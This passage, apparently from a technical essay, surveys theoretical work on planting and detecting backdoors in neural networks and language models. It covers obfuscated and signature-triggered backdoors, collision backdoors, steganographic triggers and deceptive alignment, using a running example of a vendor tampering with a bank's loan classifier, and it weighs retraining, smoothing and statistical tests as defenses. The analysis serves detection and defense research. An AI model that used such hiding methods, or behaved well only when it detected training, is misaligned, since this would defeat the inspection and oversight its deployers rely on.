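2. The second also contains a check. It runs some low-order bits of the input through the generator and tests whether the result equals a stored string of 2λ truly random bits. There are only 2^λ seeds for 2^(2λ) possible strings, so with λ = 128 the chance that any seed at all produces the stored string is at most 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The check therefore almost certainly never succeeds, and this program behaves exactly as the clean one does. Obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
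3. The third stores the generator's output on a secret seed in place of the random string. No efficient algorithm can detect the substitution, but the check now succeeds for anyone who puts the secret seed in the input.

The clean network is thus indistinguishable from one with a working backdoor. Anyone who saw a triggered input could easily copy the seed, so the full construction also requires a valid signature on the rest of the input. This makes the backdoor non-replicable as well as white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues had left open whether a backdoor could have both properties under a natural training procedure.

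Obfuscation works on circuits of simple logical operations, so the trainer converts the network into a circuit, obfuscates it and converts the result back into a network. The conversion introduces small rounding differences.

Backdooring a language model takes an extra step, because text has no low-order bits to hold a seed and a signature. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a method of steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, and use it to put the trigger into a prompt that can still read as a normal request. When the trigger is present, a second, malicious model chosen by the trainer produces the answer.

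Nobody is likely to receive such a model soon. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical, because indistinguishability obfuscation is very inefficient.

Bogdanov and colleagues also object that the honest models must themselves contain obfuscated circuits, which matters more to a buyer than the cost. The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated one, so it does not cover a bank that expects an ordinary network. If that bank found an obfuscated circuit in its loan classifier, it could not tell whether the circuit had a backdoor, but it could reject the classifier. Kalavasis and colleagues had already argued that firms have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting their designs and private training data. But a buyer who accepts obfuscation for these reasons loses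 most of the benefit of reading the weights.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing would barely detect

The constructions so far hide a backdoor only from efficient testers. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible secret vector in the Fourier network and find the slices. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result of a different kind, in which the backdoored and honest models are statistically close, so that even unlimited computing gives a tester only a small advantage. Their theorem applies to deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

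- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of Gaussian random numbers, which training never changes. It turns n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that a small change in what enters them cannot cause a very large change in what leaves them, and a large change cannot cause a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the values from 0 to 255 in an image file.

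Random first layers of this sort have a legitimate use in shrinking data while roughly preserving the distances between inputs. The second constraint is harder to meet, because layers after the first cannot reduce the number of values, since this would merge some inputs that are far apart. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary classifiers, such as the bank's approve-or-deny classifier, which reduce their input to a few possible answers. The networks it does cover output an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar inputs.

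The backdoor produces colliding pairs. Two different inputs x and x′ are a δ-colliding pair if the model's outputs on them are at most δ apart. This is the reverse of the loan example, because a substantial change to the input leaves the output almost unchanged. Suppose the bank checks identity documents by comparing the embedding of a new scan with a stored one. Someone with the backdoor could alter the scan throughout and still get a match. They could not choose the alteration, because the secret is a fixed random pattern.

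The trainer makes this pattern, z, by choosing +1 or −1 at random for each of the n inputs. In a matrix without the backdoor, each row's inner product with z is around √n in size. The trainer instead picks a tiny value for each row's inner product and draws the row from the Gaussian distribution restricted to rows that give that value. The matrix then maps z almost to zero, so it maps x and x + z to almost the same point. The later layers cannot magnify the difference much.

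The resulting matrix is not perfectly Gaussian, because the procedure is more likely to produce matrices with more patterns like z. Most of the proof shows that the number of such patterns varies little between honest matrices, which keeps the distortion small.

Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any tester could have in telling an honest model from a backdoored one, even with unlimited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues show that when the tester sees the whole model, including every weight, this distance is of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors.

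Backdoor strength measures what the secret is worth. It is the smallest output distance that an efficient stranger can achieve with any pair of inputs, divided by the largest output distance that the trainer gets when adding z to an input. A strength of 1,000 means that the trainer's collisions are at least 1,000 times tighter than a stranger's best. The proven strength is of order

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × distortion),

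again up to smaller factors, where the distortion is how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

### One setting worked through

For a 10-layer model with n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 outputs from the first layer, √(m/n) is 0.1. The theorem does not specify its constants, but if this were the exact limit, a tester who faced equal odds of an honest and a backdoored model would be right at most 55 percent of the time.

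Since n/m is 100, the calculation starts with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Dividing by √(nm), which is 1,000, gives a strength of 1.3 × 10²⁷ before accounting for distortion. The theorem uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant, commonly 0.01, so each layer can stretch some distances 100 times as much as others. Over ten layers, this distortion can reduce the strength by a factor of 10²⁰, to about 13 million. If each weight matrix after the first also stretches some directions twice as much as others, the strength falls to about 25,000. With 14 layers, it would be below 1 even without that extra stretching, and the theorem would provide no guarantee.

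An advantage of order √(m/n) is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as a power of n. Bogdanov and colleagues achieve it with a simple test that adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. In the example, an honest matrix gives a total of about 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. A backdoored matrix gives about 100 less on average, because fixing each row's inner product with z reduces how much the row can vary.

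A shift of 100 is almost undetectable in one model. It would become detectable if Snoogle sold many models, each with its own planted pattern, because the shifts add up faster than the random variation. Across about 1,800 such models, the combined shift would reach three standard deviations. Extra reference models would not help, because the tester already knows the exact distribution of untampered Gaussian numbers.

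The collision backdoor and the Fourier backdoor both rely on lattice problems being hard, but in different ways. If someone found a fast way to solve those problems, the Fourier backdoor could become detectable. The collision backdoor would stay just as well hidden, since the bound on total variation distance doesn't assume hardness, but it would lose its strength because outsiders could also find good collisions.

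Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grayscale pictures of clothing. The first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A linear classifier that used the network's embeddings reached about 89 percent accuracy, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models, so a network can satisfy the constraints and still learn something. The demonstration shows that the method runs, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this size, because n/m is only about 3 and the formula gives a strength well below 1 even before any distortion.

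In a separate experiment on single layers with 100 inputs, they planted patterns that the matrix mapped to within a few ten-billionths of zero. The best of three search algorithms, run without the secret, found only patterns mapped to within 0.03 to 0.13 of zero. This backdoor is far stronger than the theorem guarantees, but they acknowledge that a tester with unlimited time could find the planted pattern and know that someone had put it there, because an honest matrix would almost never contain such a good one. They think it plausible that efficient testers still could not do this. The evidence is thin, and includes a standard test of whether numbers are Gaussian, which found nothing unusual in a matrix with 30 outputs.

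### When a stranger can do better without the key

Bogdanov and colleagues report that the Fourier-features backdoor has a strength below one, meaning that someone who has never seen the secret vector can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the vector provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

A rough calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the secret vector has 100 nonzero entries and a length of 20. A stranger who changes a single entry of the input by 1 turns each feature's angle by a random amount, typically about a full circle. This scrambles all the features, so the weighted sum has about an even chance of changing sign. If the decision doesn't change, the stranger can try another entry instead, and will soon flip the decision with a change of length 1, compared with the length of 20 required when using the trainer's key.

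Goldwasser and colleagues had argued the opposite, that the changes that trigger their backdoor are far smaller than those needed to fool a classifier without using a backdoor. They put the larger changes at about √d for an input with d entries, or 100 when d is 10,000. But that figure comes from theorems showing that most inputs lie within about this distance of a classifier's decision boundary, so it is an upper limit. The boundary may be much closer for a particular network.

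The ReLU backdoor looks weak for a similar reason. Suppose that inputs have length 1 and that the secret direction has 50 percent more variance than the others. An average feature is then about 0.40 on an ordinary input. Moving the input a distance of 3 along the secret direction raises the average to about 1.52. Anyone can move the input the same distance without the secret by multiplying it by 4, which raises the average to about 1.60, although the key holder has to change fewer entries.

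Whether these constructions count as backdoors depends on the definition. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of an undetectable backdoor does not require that only the trainer can change the model's answers, so the Fourier construction satisfies it. The construction is also convenient for Snoogle, because one vector works on almost every application without trial and error. But a stranger who can query the classifier could offer a competing profile-cleaning service, and an honestly trained network of this type would be just as easy to fool. The bank's main problem is that the training method produces fragile classifiers, so it would gain little by catching Snoogle and retraining with the same method.

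Bogdanov and colleagues count a backdoor as meaningful only if its strength is above one, which fits the bank's concern better. Their own construction meets this condition, but it is a backdoor only in a loose sense, for a different reason. When the planted value is large enough for the theorem to apply, an honest matrix almost certainly contains patterns like z too, although nobody can find them. An honest model therefore has the same kind of flaw, and planting only ensures that the trainer knows one of the patterns.

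Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use z honestly, to prove who trained a model, by showing that it gives almost the same output on z as on an input of all zeros. Anyone could check this with two queries. A tester without z who compares the weights or outputs with those of honest models has almost no difference to find. The backdoored and honest models differ in how the trainer drew the first layer's random numbers, so certifying those numbers would stop this backdoor even though inspecting the finished network would not.

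## Comparing answers on live inputs

A tester who has to come up with a triggered input cannot detect the signature backdoor. In a live comparison, Snoogle's customers supply the triggered inputs. The bank can send the same applications to a reference model, which treats the signature as ordinary form contents. If the reference model denies a loan that the suspect model approves, the bank has found a triggered input. If both models approve the loan, the customer would probably have got it without the signature.

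A bank with a good independent reference model has little reason to buy Snoogle's. Live comparison is more useful if a cheaper reference is good enough. One way to get one is to train it on the suspect model's own answers, which provably works for some kinds of model, although it sounds circular.

### A game with a random trigger

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues treat live detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Each model is a function that takes n bits and returns 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions the attacker must choose from.

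1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws an input x\* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows x\*, chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender must say which.

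The defender has white-box access and can draw random inputs with the function's answers on them. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defense wins with probability at least 1 − δ, even against an attacker who knows the defense. In the loan example, a randomly chosen customer pays Snoogle, which alters its classifier to reverse the decision on that customer's application.

The order of the steps matters because an attacker who saw x\* before choosing f could make the backdoor undetectable. Suppose each function returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose an f that returns 1 at x\* and an f\* that returns 1 at some other random input, so that the backdoor removes an exception at x\* instead of adding one. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would have a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, and could only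 guess which function it had.

Assuming a random trigger excludes some real attacks. Snoogle manufactures its signed applications, so they are not random draws from the ordinary ones. Christiano and colleagues wanted to study deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to behave cooperatively only when it detects signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the trigger need not be random there either. They also warn against relying on retraining in that case, since the same kind of training produced the behavior.

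### Training fresh copies on the suspect's answers

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that approve everyone above some income has a VC dimension of 1, because such rules can give a single applicant either decision but can't approve the poorer of two applicants and deny the richer. More flexible classes have higher VC dimensions.

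Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that an attacker can limit any defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. Neither bound falls below one half, since the defender can always guess. If d is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the best defender wins between 99.85 and 99.995 percent of the time.

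A rarer trigger makes the live defender's job easier, although it makes the offline tester's job harder. The defense works by retraining:

1. Draw a sample of random inputs and record the suspect model's answers on them.
2. Use this sample to predict the answer on the doubtful input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, and raise an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect model's answer.

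The predictions come from inputs on which the backdoor almost never acts, so they tend to match what the original function would have returned. A larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to contain an input that the backdoor affects, so Christiano and colleagues compromise on about 1/(5ε) inputs. If ε is one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs and at most a 20 percent chance of containing an affected one. The majority vote makes up for the contaminated samples.

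The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. A practical defender needs a class that is efficiently learnable. For such a class, a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn a close approximation to any function in the class from random labeled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender can then use the learning algorithm to make the predictions, if ε is small enough. The bank would train fresh copies on the suspect classifier's answers and compare their answers with the classifier's on each new application. The proof requires about 200 × ln(1/δ) copies, or about 1,400 if the bank accepts an error rate of one in a thousand.

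Christiano and colleagues think a related method may be better suited to real backdoors. The defender randomly draws just one function from those that mostly agree with the suspect model, favoring the closest ones, and compares its output with the suspect model's on the doubtful input. The defender might approximate this draw by adding random noise to the suspect model's weights. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor.

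Sometimes the defender needs no second model. A decision tree reaches its answer by testing one field after another, and the endpoints of its paths are called leaves. Suppose the fields are random yes-or-no values, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 10 billion. The defender can raise an alarm whenever an input's path tests 17 or more different fields. Fewer than 1 percent of random inputs reach a leaf that deep in an honest tree, but an attacker who changes so few answers must nearly always give the trigger a path that long. This check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, but it requires white-box access. Christiano and colleagues have few other examples of defenses that inspect how a model arrives at an answer.

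### A model that no efficient defender can check

Retraining cannot protect every kind of model. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which neural networks can imitate, has no efficient defense if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their attacker uses a pseudorandom function with a key that can be "punctured" at one input. Someone who holds the punctured key can compute the function everywhere else, but the value at the missing input looks random to them. The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

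1. The original, f, computes the pseudorandom function with its full key.
2. An intermediate program has a key punctured at x\* and a stored copy of the correct bit for x\*. It gives the same answers as f on every input, so obfuscation hides the change.
3. The backdoored program, f\*, stores the opposite bit. A defender with only the punctured key cannot tell, because either bit is equally plausible.

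The defender has the program's code and the triggered input, yet does at most negligibly better than guessing. Fresh copies don't help, because nobody can learn a pseudorandom function from examples.

An independent reference model would help. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger, and holding that key amounts to having an exact clean copy of f. The theorem therefore limits what a bank can learn from the suspect model alone, but it does not rule out comparison with a model that someone else trained on real loan outcomes.

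The attacker in this construction writes the function directly. As Kaneko points out, an attacker who can only poison the training labels cannot do this, so the negative result does not apply to poisoned data.

### How many alarms are attacks

Models without backdoors also disagree on live inputs. Suppose that the suspect model and a reference model disagree on 5 percent of applications (actual rates vary from task to task), and that one application in 100,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 applications, the bank gets about 5,000 false alarms and one real alarm. If it receives that many applications in a year, its staff must review about 20 alarms every working day to catch one of Snoogle's customers.

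The bank could instead raise an alarm only when several references all disagree with the suspect model. The references' false alarm rates can be multiplied together only if the suspect model makes no mistakes unrelated to a backdoor and each reference errs independently of the others. In that case, at 5 percent each, two references would leave 250 false alarms and three would leave about 13.

If the suspect model is an honest model of the same quality as the references, requiring a second reference to disagree with it only halves the false alarms. When three such models choose between two answers and don't all agree, one differs from the other two, and each is equally likely to be that one. In these cases, a given reference disagrees with the suspect model two times in three, and both references disagree with it one time in three.

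The benefit of adding more reference models depends on why honest models disagree. The table gives the expected number of false alarms per 100,000 applications under three assumptions about these disagreements. Under each assumption, the suspect model disagrees with any single reference on 5 percent of applications.

| References that must all disagree | Only the references make mistakes, independently | All models make independent mistakes | All models are unsure about the same 10 percent |
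|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 13 | 2,375 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2,253 | 313 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1,979 | 10 |

In the third column, each model gives the wrong answer on about 2.6 percent of applications. Most alarms then come from ordinary errors by the suspect model, and additional reference models only confirm those errors. In the last column, each model in effect chooses between two answers at random on the same 10 percent of applications, so ten reference models seldom all disagree with the suspect model.

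Requiring every reference to disagree also lets some attacks through. If each reference has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a triggered application, three references all deny it 86 percent of the time, but ten do so only 60 percent of the time. If the references carried the same backdoor, the comparison would not detect it.

Once investigators have confirmed some attacks, the bank may be able to screen for the trigger directly. If the attacker planted the backdoor by poisoning labels, the confirmed attacks can serve as the labeled triggers that Kaneko's defender needs. Some labels can be wrong, but investigators who mislabel 10 percent of the examples need about 1.6 times as many, by the standard bound that Kaneko cites. Unreviewed alarms would be useless as labels when only one in 5,000 is an attack.

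### Acting only on borderline cases

The bank can reduce false alarms further by using the reference models' probabilities. If the references estimate an applicant's chance of repayment to be very close to the approval threshold, a disagreement is weak evidence of a backdoor. The bank might therefore investigate only the cases in which the references' estimates are well below the threshold but the suspect model approves the loan. Snoogle can respond by using its backdoor only for applicants near the threshold.

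Suppose again that honest models are evenly split on the same 10 percent of applications, or 10,000 out of 100,000. On each of these, a reference model disagrees with the suspect model half the time, whatever the suspect model answers. The overall disagreement rate therefore stays at 5 percent even if Snoogle dictates all 10,000 decisions.

The bank could learn more from the number of approvals. An honest model that decided each borderline case by a coin toss would approve about 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50. If Snoogle sells approvals to 100 borderline applicants, the total rises by only about 50, because an honest model would have approved about half of them anyway. That increase is well within normal variation. A larger scheme, or one that always favored the same district, could show up in the bank's totals if someone thought to count approvals for the relevant group.

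Snoogle loses some business by being this careful, because it can no longer get a loan for a hopeless applicant. But it can still sell something of value, and the bank cannot call any single decision wrong, since an honestly trained model might have made the same one.

This kind of tampering fits the broad definition of a backdoor that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They define a backdoor as any procedure that maliciously picks one model from the many that can be equally accurate on average. They aim to make the malicious choice harmless without first detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none, and credit the analogy to Or Zamir.

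### Smoothing

Goldwasser and colleagues had already proposed one such remedy, a form of randomized smoothing, in their 2022 paper on planting backdoors. It applies to models that return a number, such as a credit score between −1 and 1. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs the copies through the suspect model and averages the scores.

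Two applications that are close together have very similar sets of noisy copies, so their average scores are similar too. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed scores of two inputs at distance r differ by at most about 3.84 × r/σ, however the trainer built the model. About 1,060 copies are enough to estimate a smoothed score to within 0.1 with 99 percent confidence, whatever the size of the input.

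The noise also blurs differences between inputs that should affect the score. If inputs are spread evenly over a region and the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error for inputs with d entries. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example where L is 1/d^(3/4) and σ is the model's original error times d^(1/4), so smoothing at most triples the error.

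For an input with 10,000 entries and an original error of 0.05, this gives noise of 0.5 and an error of at most 0.15. The guarantee is very weak at this size. It keeps the scores of two inputs within 0.25 of each other only if the inputs are no more than about 0.03 apart, and the input would need about 9 billion entries for the guarantee to cover a change of 1 in a single entry. Smoothing may work better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggesting that several ordinary networks remain accurate after smoothing. The bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own data, and the limit on how fast the smoothed score can change holds whatever that accuracy is.

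Smoothing works only if the noise is large compared with the change that triggers the backdoor. If Snoogle knows σ, it can design a trigger that changes the application by more than σ, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. In the extreme case, the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the classifier useless for honest customers.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also object that smoothing gives a correct answer only if the suspect model is right on most inputs near the one in question. Snoogle can favor one customer by making the classifier approve every application close to that customer's. Smoothing averages over these nearby applications, so it still returns an approval, and the region is too small to affect the classifier's overall accuracy.

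### Recomputing the answer from random inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by querying the suspect model far from the doubtful input. The idea comes from work in the 1980s and 1990s on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo 1,000 gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs, and someone needs 37 + 85. They can pick a random number, say 20, and have the program compute 37 + 20, then 85 − 20, and then the sum of the two results. The program gets all three steps right about 61 percent of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if 37 + 85 is an input the program gets wrong.

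The same approach works for a credit score that is close to a linear function of the application, meaning a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant:

1. Choose two random applications that lie on a straight line with the doubtful one. Each of the two, taken alone, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted range.
2. Get the suspect model's scores for both.
3. Extend the line through the two scores to the doubtful application.
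4. Repeat with new pairs and take the median.

If the two random applications are on the same side of the doubtful one, 8 and 10 units away, and score 60 and 65, the score rises by 2.5 per unit and the doubtful application should get 40. The suspect model never receives the doubtful application, so Snoogle gains nothing by building in a special answer for it.

Small errors grow when the line is extended. If the 60 should have been 61, the result should have been 45, so an error of 1 has become an error of 5. In the proof, errors can grow by a factor of up to 20n, where n is the number of entries. With 100 entries, a model whose scores are usually within 0.01 of the truth could therefore give repaired scores that are off by as much as 20. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a version whose errors grow somewhat more slowly with n and are not systematically too high or too low. This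 version needs some correctly labeled data, and the noise in those labels must be harmless.

The basic method needs no labeled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas training a new linear model takes a number of examples proportional to n. The method extends to polynomials of degree k by using k + 1 points on each line, but the errors then grow roughly as (nk²)^k, which is 160,000 for 100 entries and degree 2.

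For yes-or-no inputs, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can replace the entire model at once. If each input is written as +1 or −1, every function of the inputs is a weighted sum of products of some of them. They call a function Fourier-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least a threshold τ in size. When the correct answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function, any sufficiently accurate model must give noticeable weight to the same products. The bank can find these products by querying the suspect model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. It then estimates the weights from its own labeled data, so the new model keeps almost nothing that Snoogle could have chosen.

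Decision trees of limited depth are Fourier-heavy, as are functions that depend on only a few of their input variables. But the suspect model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)². For trees of depth 3, τ is 1/4, so the model may be wrong on at most about one input in 2,300. With 1,000 input variables and a depth of about 10, the limit is around one in 36 million.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, unlike Christiano and colleagues, let the attacker choose the doubtful input. This fits Snoogle's profile-cleaning service better than a random trigger does, but they assume that the attacker can't control the distribution of inputs or the correct answers. All their methods need only black-box access, so they work even if nobody could detect the backdoor by inspecting the weights.

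The bank can check the suspect model's accuracy with a modest number of labeled applications, but it has to assume that the correct answers are close to one of these simple functions. The proofs also require inputs spread evenly over their range, which real loan applications are not. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if the correct answers follow no pattern, a black-box query to the suspect model is no more useful than another labeled example, and the bank might as well train its own model.

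## Rare triggers, normal disagreement and the number of queries needed

Before it signs the contract, the bank can only compare the models offline, which amounts to a statistical test. The signal is the extra disagreement that the planted behavior causes, and the noise is the disagreement that would exist without it.

### Hitting a rare trigger by chance

Suppose that a share p of the inputs a tester might draw contain the trigger. One random query misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent queries all miss it with probability

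(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If each random query has probability p of being a triggered input, the chance that n queries include none falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. A tester therefore needs about 3/p random queries for a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

For a trigger found in one input in a million, that means 3 million queries, or 50 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. For one in a billion, it means 3 billion queries and 35 days. If p is 2⁻¹²⁸, the tester needs about 10³⁹ queries, which would take 3 × 10²⁸ years. The signature backdoor is the extreme case, since even a tester who chooses queries cleverly can't find a trigger without forging a signature.

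By the same rule, if the bank runs 10,000 old applications and sees no planted behavior, it can be 95 percent confident that the trigger occurs in fewer than about one in 3,300 applications of that kind. A bank that receives 100,000 applications a year could still get about 30 that contain the trigger. If the attack success rate is 50 percent, all the query counts double.

These counts assume that the tester recognizes the planted behavior when it appears. That is reasonable if a language model prints a customer's password, but an improperly approved loan looks like any other approved loan. If the models disagree on 5 percent of clean inputs, as assumed earlier for live comparison, 3 million applications would include three triggered ones and produce 150,000 ordinary disagreements.

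### Rare in the test, common in use

The frequency p depends on where the tester gets the inputs. Suppose the trigger in a language model is the name of a reinsurance firm. The name appears in one in 10 million general prompts, but in one in 50 prompts at an insurer that deals with the firm. A tester who runs 3 million general prompts has a 26 percent chance of including the name, while the insurer has a 95 percent chance after running 150 of its own prompts. A buyer's own records can therefore be a much better test set than a far larger public one.

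Records of past inputs don't help if the attacker sends triggered inputs on purpose, because the buyer may never have received an input containing the trigger. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest a remedy for a related problem, a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of training. The tester would draw inputs from a distribution that gives at least a small probability to every input the model might receive in use.

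The number of random queries needed to find a trigger rises steeply with the trigger's length. Suppose each query is a string of 1,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the trigger works anywhere in the string. A tester would need about 7.5 million queries for a 95 percent chance of hitting a trigger of two particular tokens in a row, and about 375 billion for a trigger of three.

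### How much clean models disagree

The 5 percent is only an illustration. Actual clean disagreement depends heavily on how much of their training two models share.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured this on models with a billion parameters. They took 25 sets of training data, each with three pretraining runs that differed only in their seed, and gave every resulting model the same safety training twice, again with different seeds. They sent all 150 models about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to talk a model out of refusing, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. The failure rates of two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984. With a different pretraining seed, the correlation fell to 0.811, and with different data as well it fell only a little further,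 to 0.779. One model's rates therefore leave about 3 percent of the variation in the other's unexplained when the two share a pretraining run, and about 34 percent when they share the data but not the pretraining seed.

If Snoogle fine-tuned a publicly available model, the bank will see much less normal disagreement when it compares Snoogle's model with other fine-tuned versions of the same public model than with separately pretrained models. But these fine-tuned reference models inherit anything wrong with the public model.

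*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, but the smaller models' did not. Predictions converged more for frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare words and content words. A backdoor that changes which names or facts appear would therefore be harder to detect, because it would act on words where normal models already disagree more.

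An honest training run can also go wrong. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared nine runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Two of the runs were much further from the other seven than those seven were from one another. Both had sudden spikes in training error, according to *PolyPythias* (2025), which analyzes fifty such runs. A tester who used the seven ordinary runs as a reference pool would have had good statistical grounds to reject either outlier, although neither contained a backdoor.

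Separately developed models disagree far more. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic disciplines. Pairs of models gave different answers to between 16 and 76 percent of the questions. Even among models that scored above 60 percent, the range was 16 to 38 percent. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), three language models chose whether to decide a clinical case, ask for more information or defer to someone else. Gemini and GPT chose differently 33.5 percent of the time, and Qwen and GPT 61.5 percent. These rates are uncertain because of the sample size, and the 95 percent interval for Gemini and GPT runs from 25 to 42.5 percent.

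Some of the noise comes from a single model answering differently on separate calls. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) scored agreement on 90 documents. GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 against its own answers from a second call and 0.203 against Claude Opus 5, a rival company's model. The older GPT-4o scored only 0.101 against itself. A tester should therefore query the suspect model twice and measure how far it agrees with itself before interpreting its disagreement with other models.

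Classifiers like the bank's also show predictive multiplicity, meaning that equally accurate models give conflicting answers. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports it in medical models, although models with more capacity disagreed less. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports it in language models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

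Prediction churn is the share of predictions that change between versions of a model. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), methods that resample the training data, such as bagging (averaging models trained on different random samples), reduced churn consistently, but averaging models that differed only in their random starting points did not. A bank that trains its own reference models could use bagging to make them more stable, but this would not change the suspect model's quirks. The paper's measured churn also varied by up to 5.6 percentage points depending on which examples were in the test set. A bank should therefore measure clean disagreement on the same inputs it uses for the suspect model, rather than use a figure from elsewhere.

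### Counting queries against a noisy background

Suppose the bank somehow knows that clean models disagree on exactly 5 percent of applications, and Snoogle's classifier has an always-active tilt that raises this to 5.1 percent. With n queries, the observed rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95/n). A conventional test accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and aims for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. For this, the change must be about 2.8 standard deviations: 1.96 to reach the alarm threshold, and another 0.84 so that four results in five land beyond it. This gives

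n ≈ 2.8² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² ≈ 370,000.

If clean models disagree on 16 percent of inputs, as the closest pairs in *Benchmark Illusion* do, the bank needs over a million queries. With the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, it could reliably detect a rise in disagreement only if it were at least about 0.9 percentage points.

Rare triggers are almost invisible in an overall disagreement rate because the number of queries needed grows with the square of the precision required. If the suspect model normally disagrees with a clean one on 5 percent of inputs, a trigger that reverses its decision makes them disagree on 95 percent of triggered inputs. A trigger that appears in a fraction p of inputs therefore raises the overall rate by 0.9p. The table compares the number of queries needed to include one triggered input with the number needed to detect the trigger's effect on a known 5 percent rate.

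| Trigger frequency | Queries to include one triggered input (95 percent chance) | Queries to detect the rise in disagreement (80 percent chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 460 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 10³⁹ | 5 × 10⁷⁶ |

A backdoor is much easier to detect when its trigger is a feature that occurs naturally. If the classifier reverses every decision for a district that supplies one application in 200, its overall rate of disagreement with the reference models rises by 0.45 percentage points, and fewer than 20,000 queries are enough to detect the increase.

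### When more queries stop helping

Nobody knows the clean rate exactly, because it differs from pair to pair. One pair of honest models might disagree on 4.7 percent of applications and another on 5.4 percent. If these rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, a rise of 0.1 points is only a third of a standard deviation. Even with unlimited queries, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would detect that rise only about 6 percent of the time.

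The bank should first check how much of the 0.3 points comes from its limited sample of applications. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that repeated trainings of standard image classifiers varied noticeably in accuracy on a test set but very little on the wider population its images came from, so most of the variation depended on which images happened to be in the test set. If the bank measured its 0.3 points on 10,000 applications, up to about 0.2 points could come from the limited sample, and more queries would remove that part.

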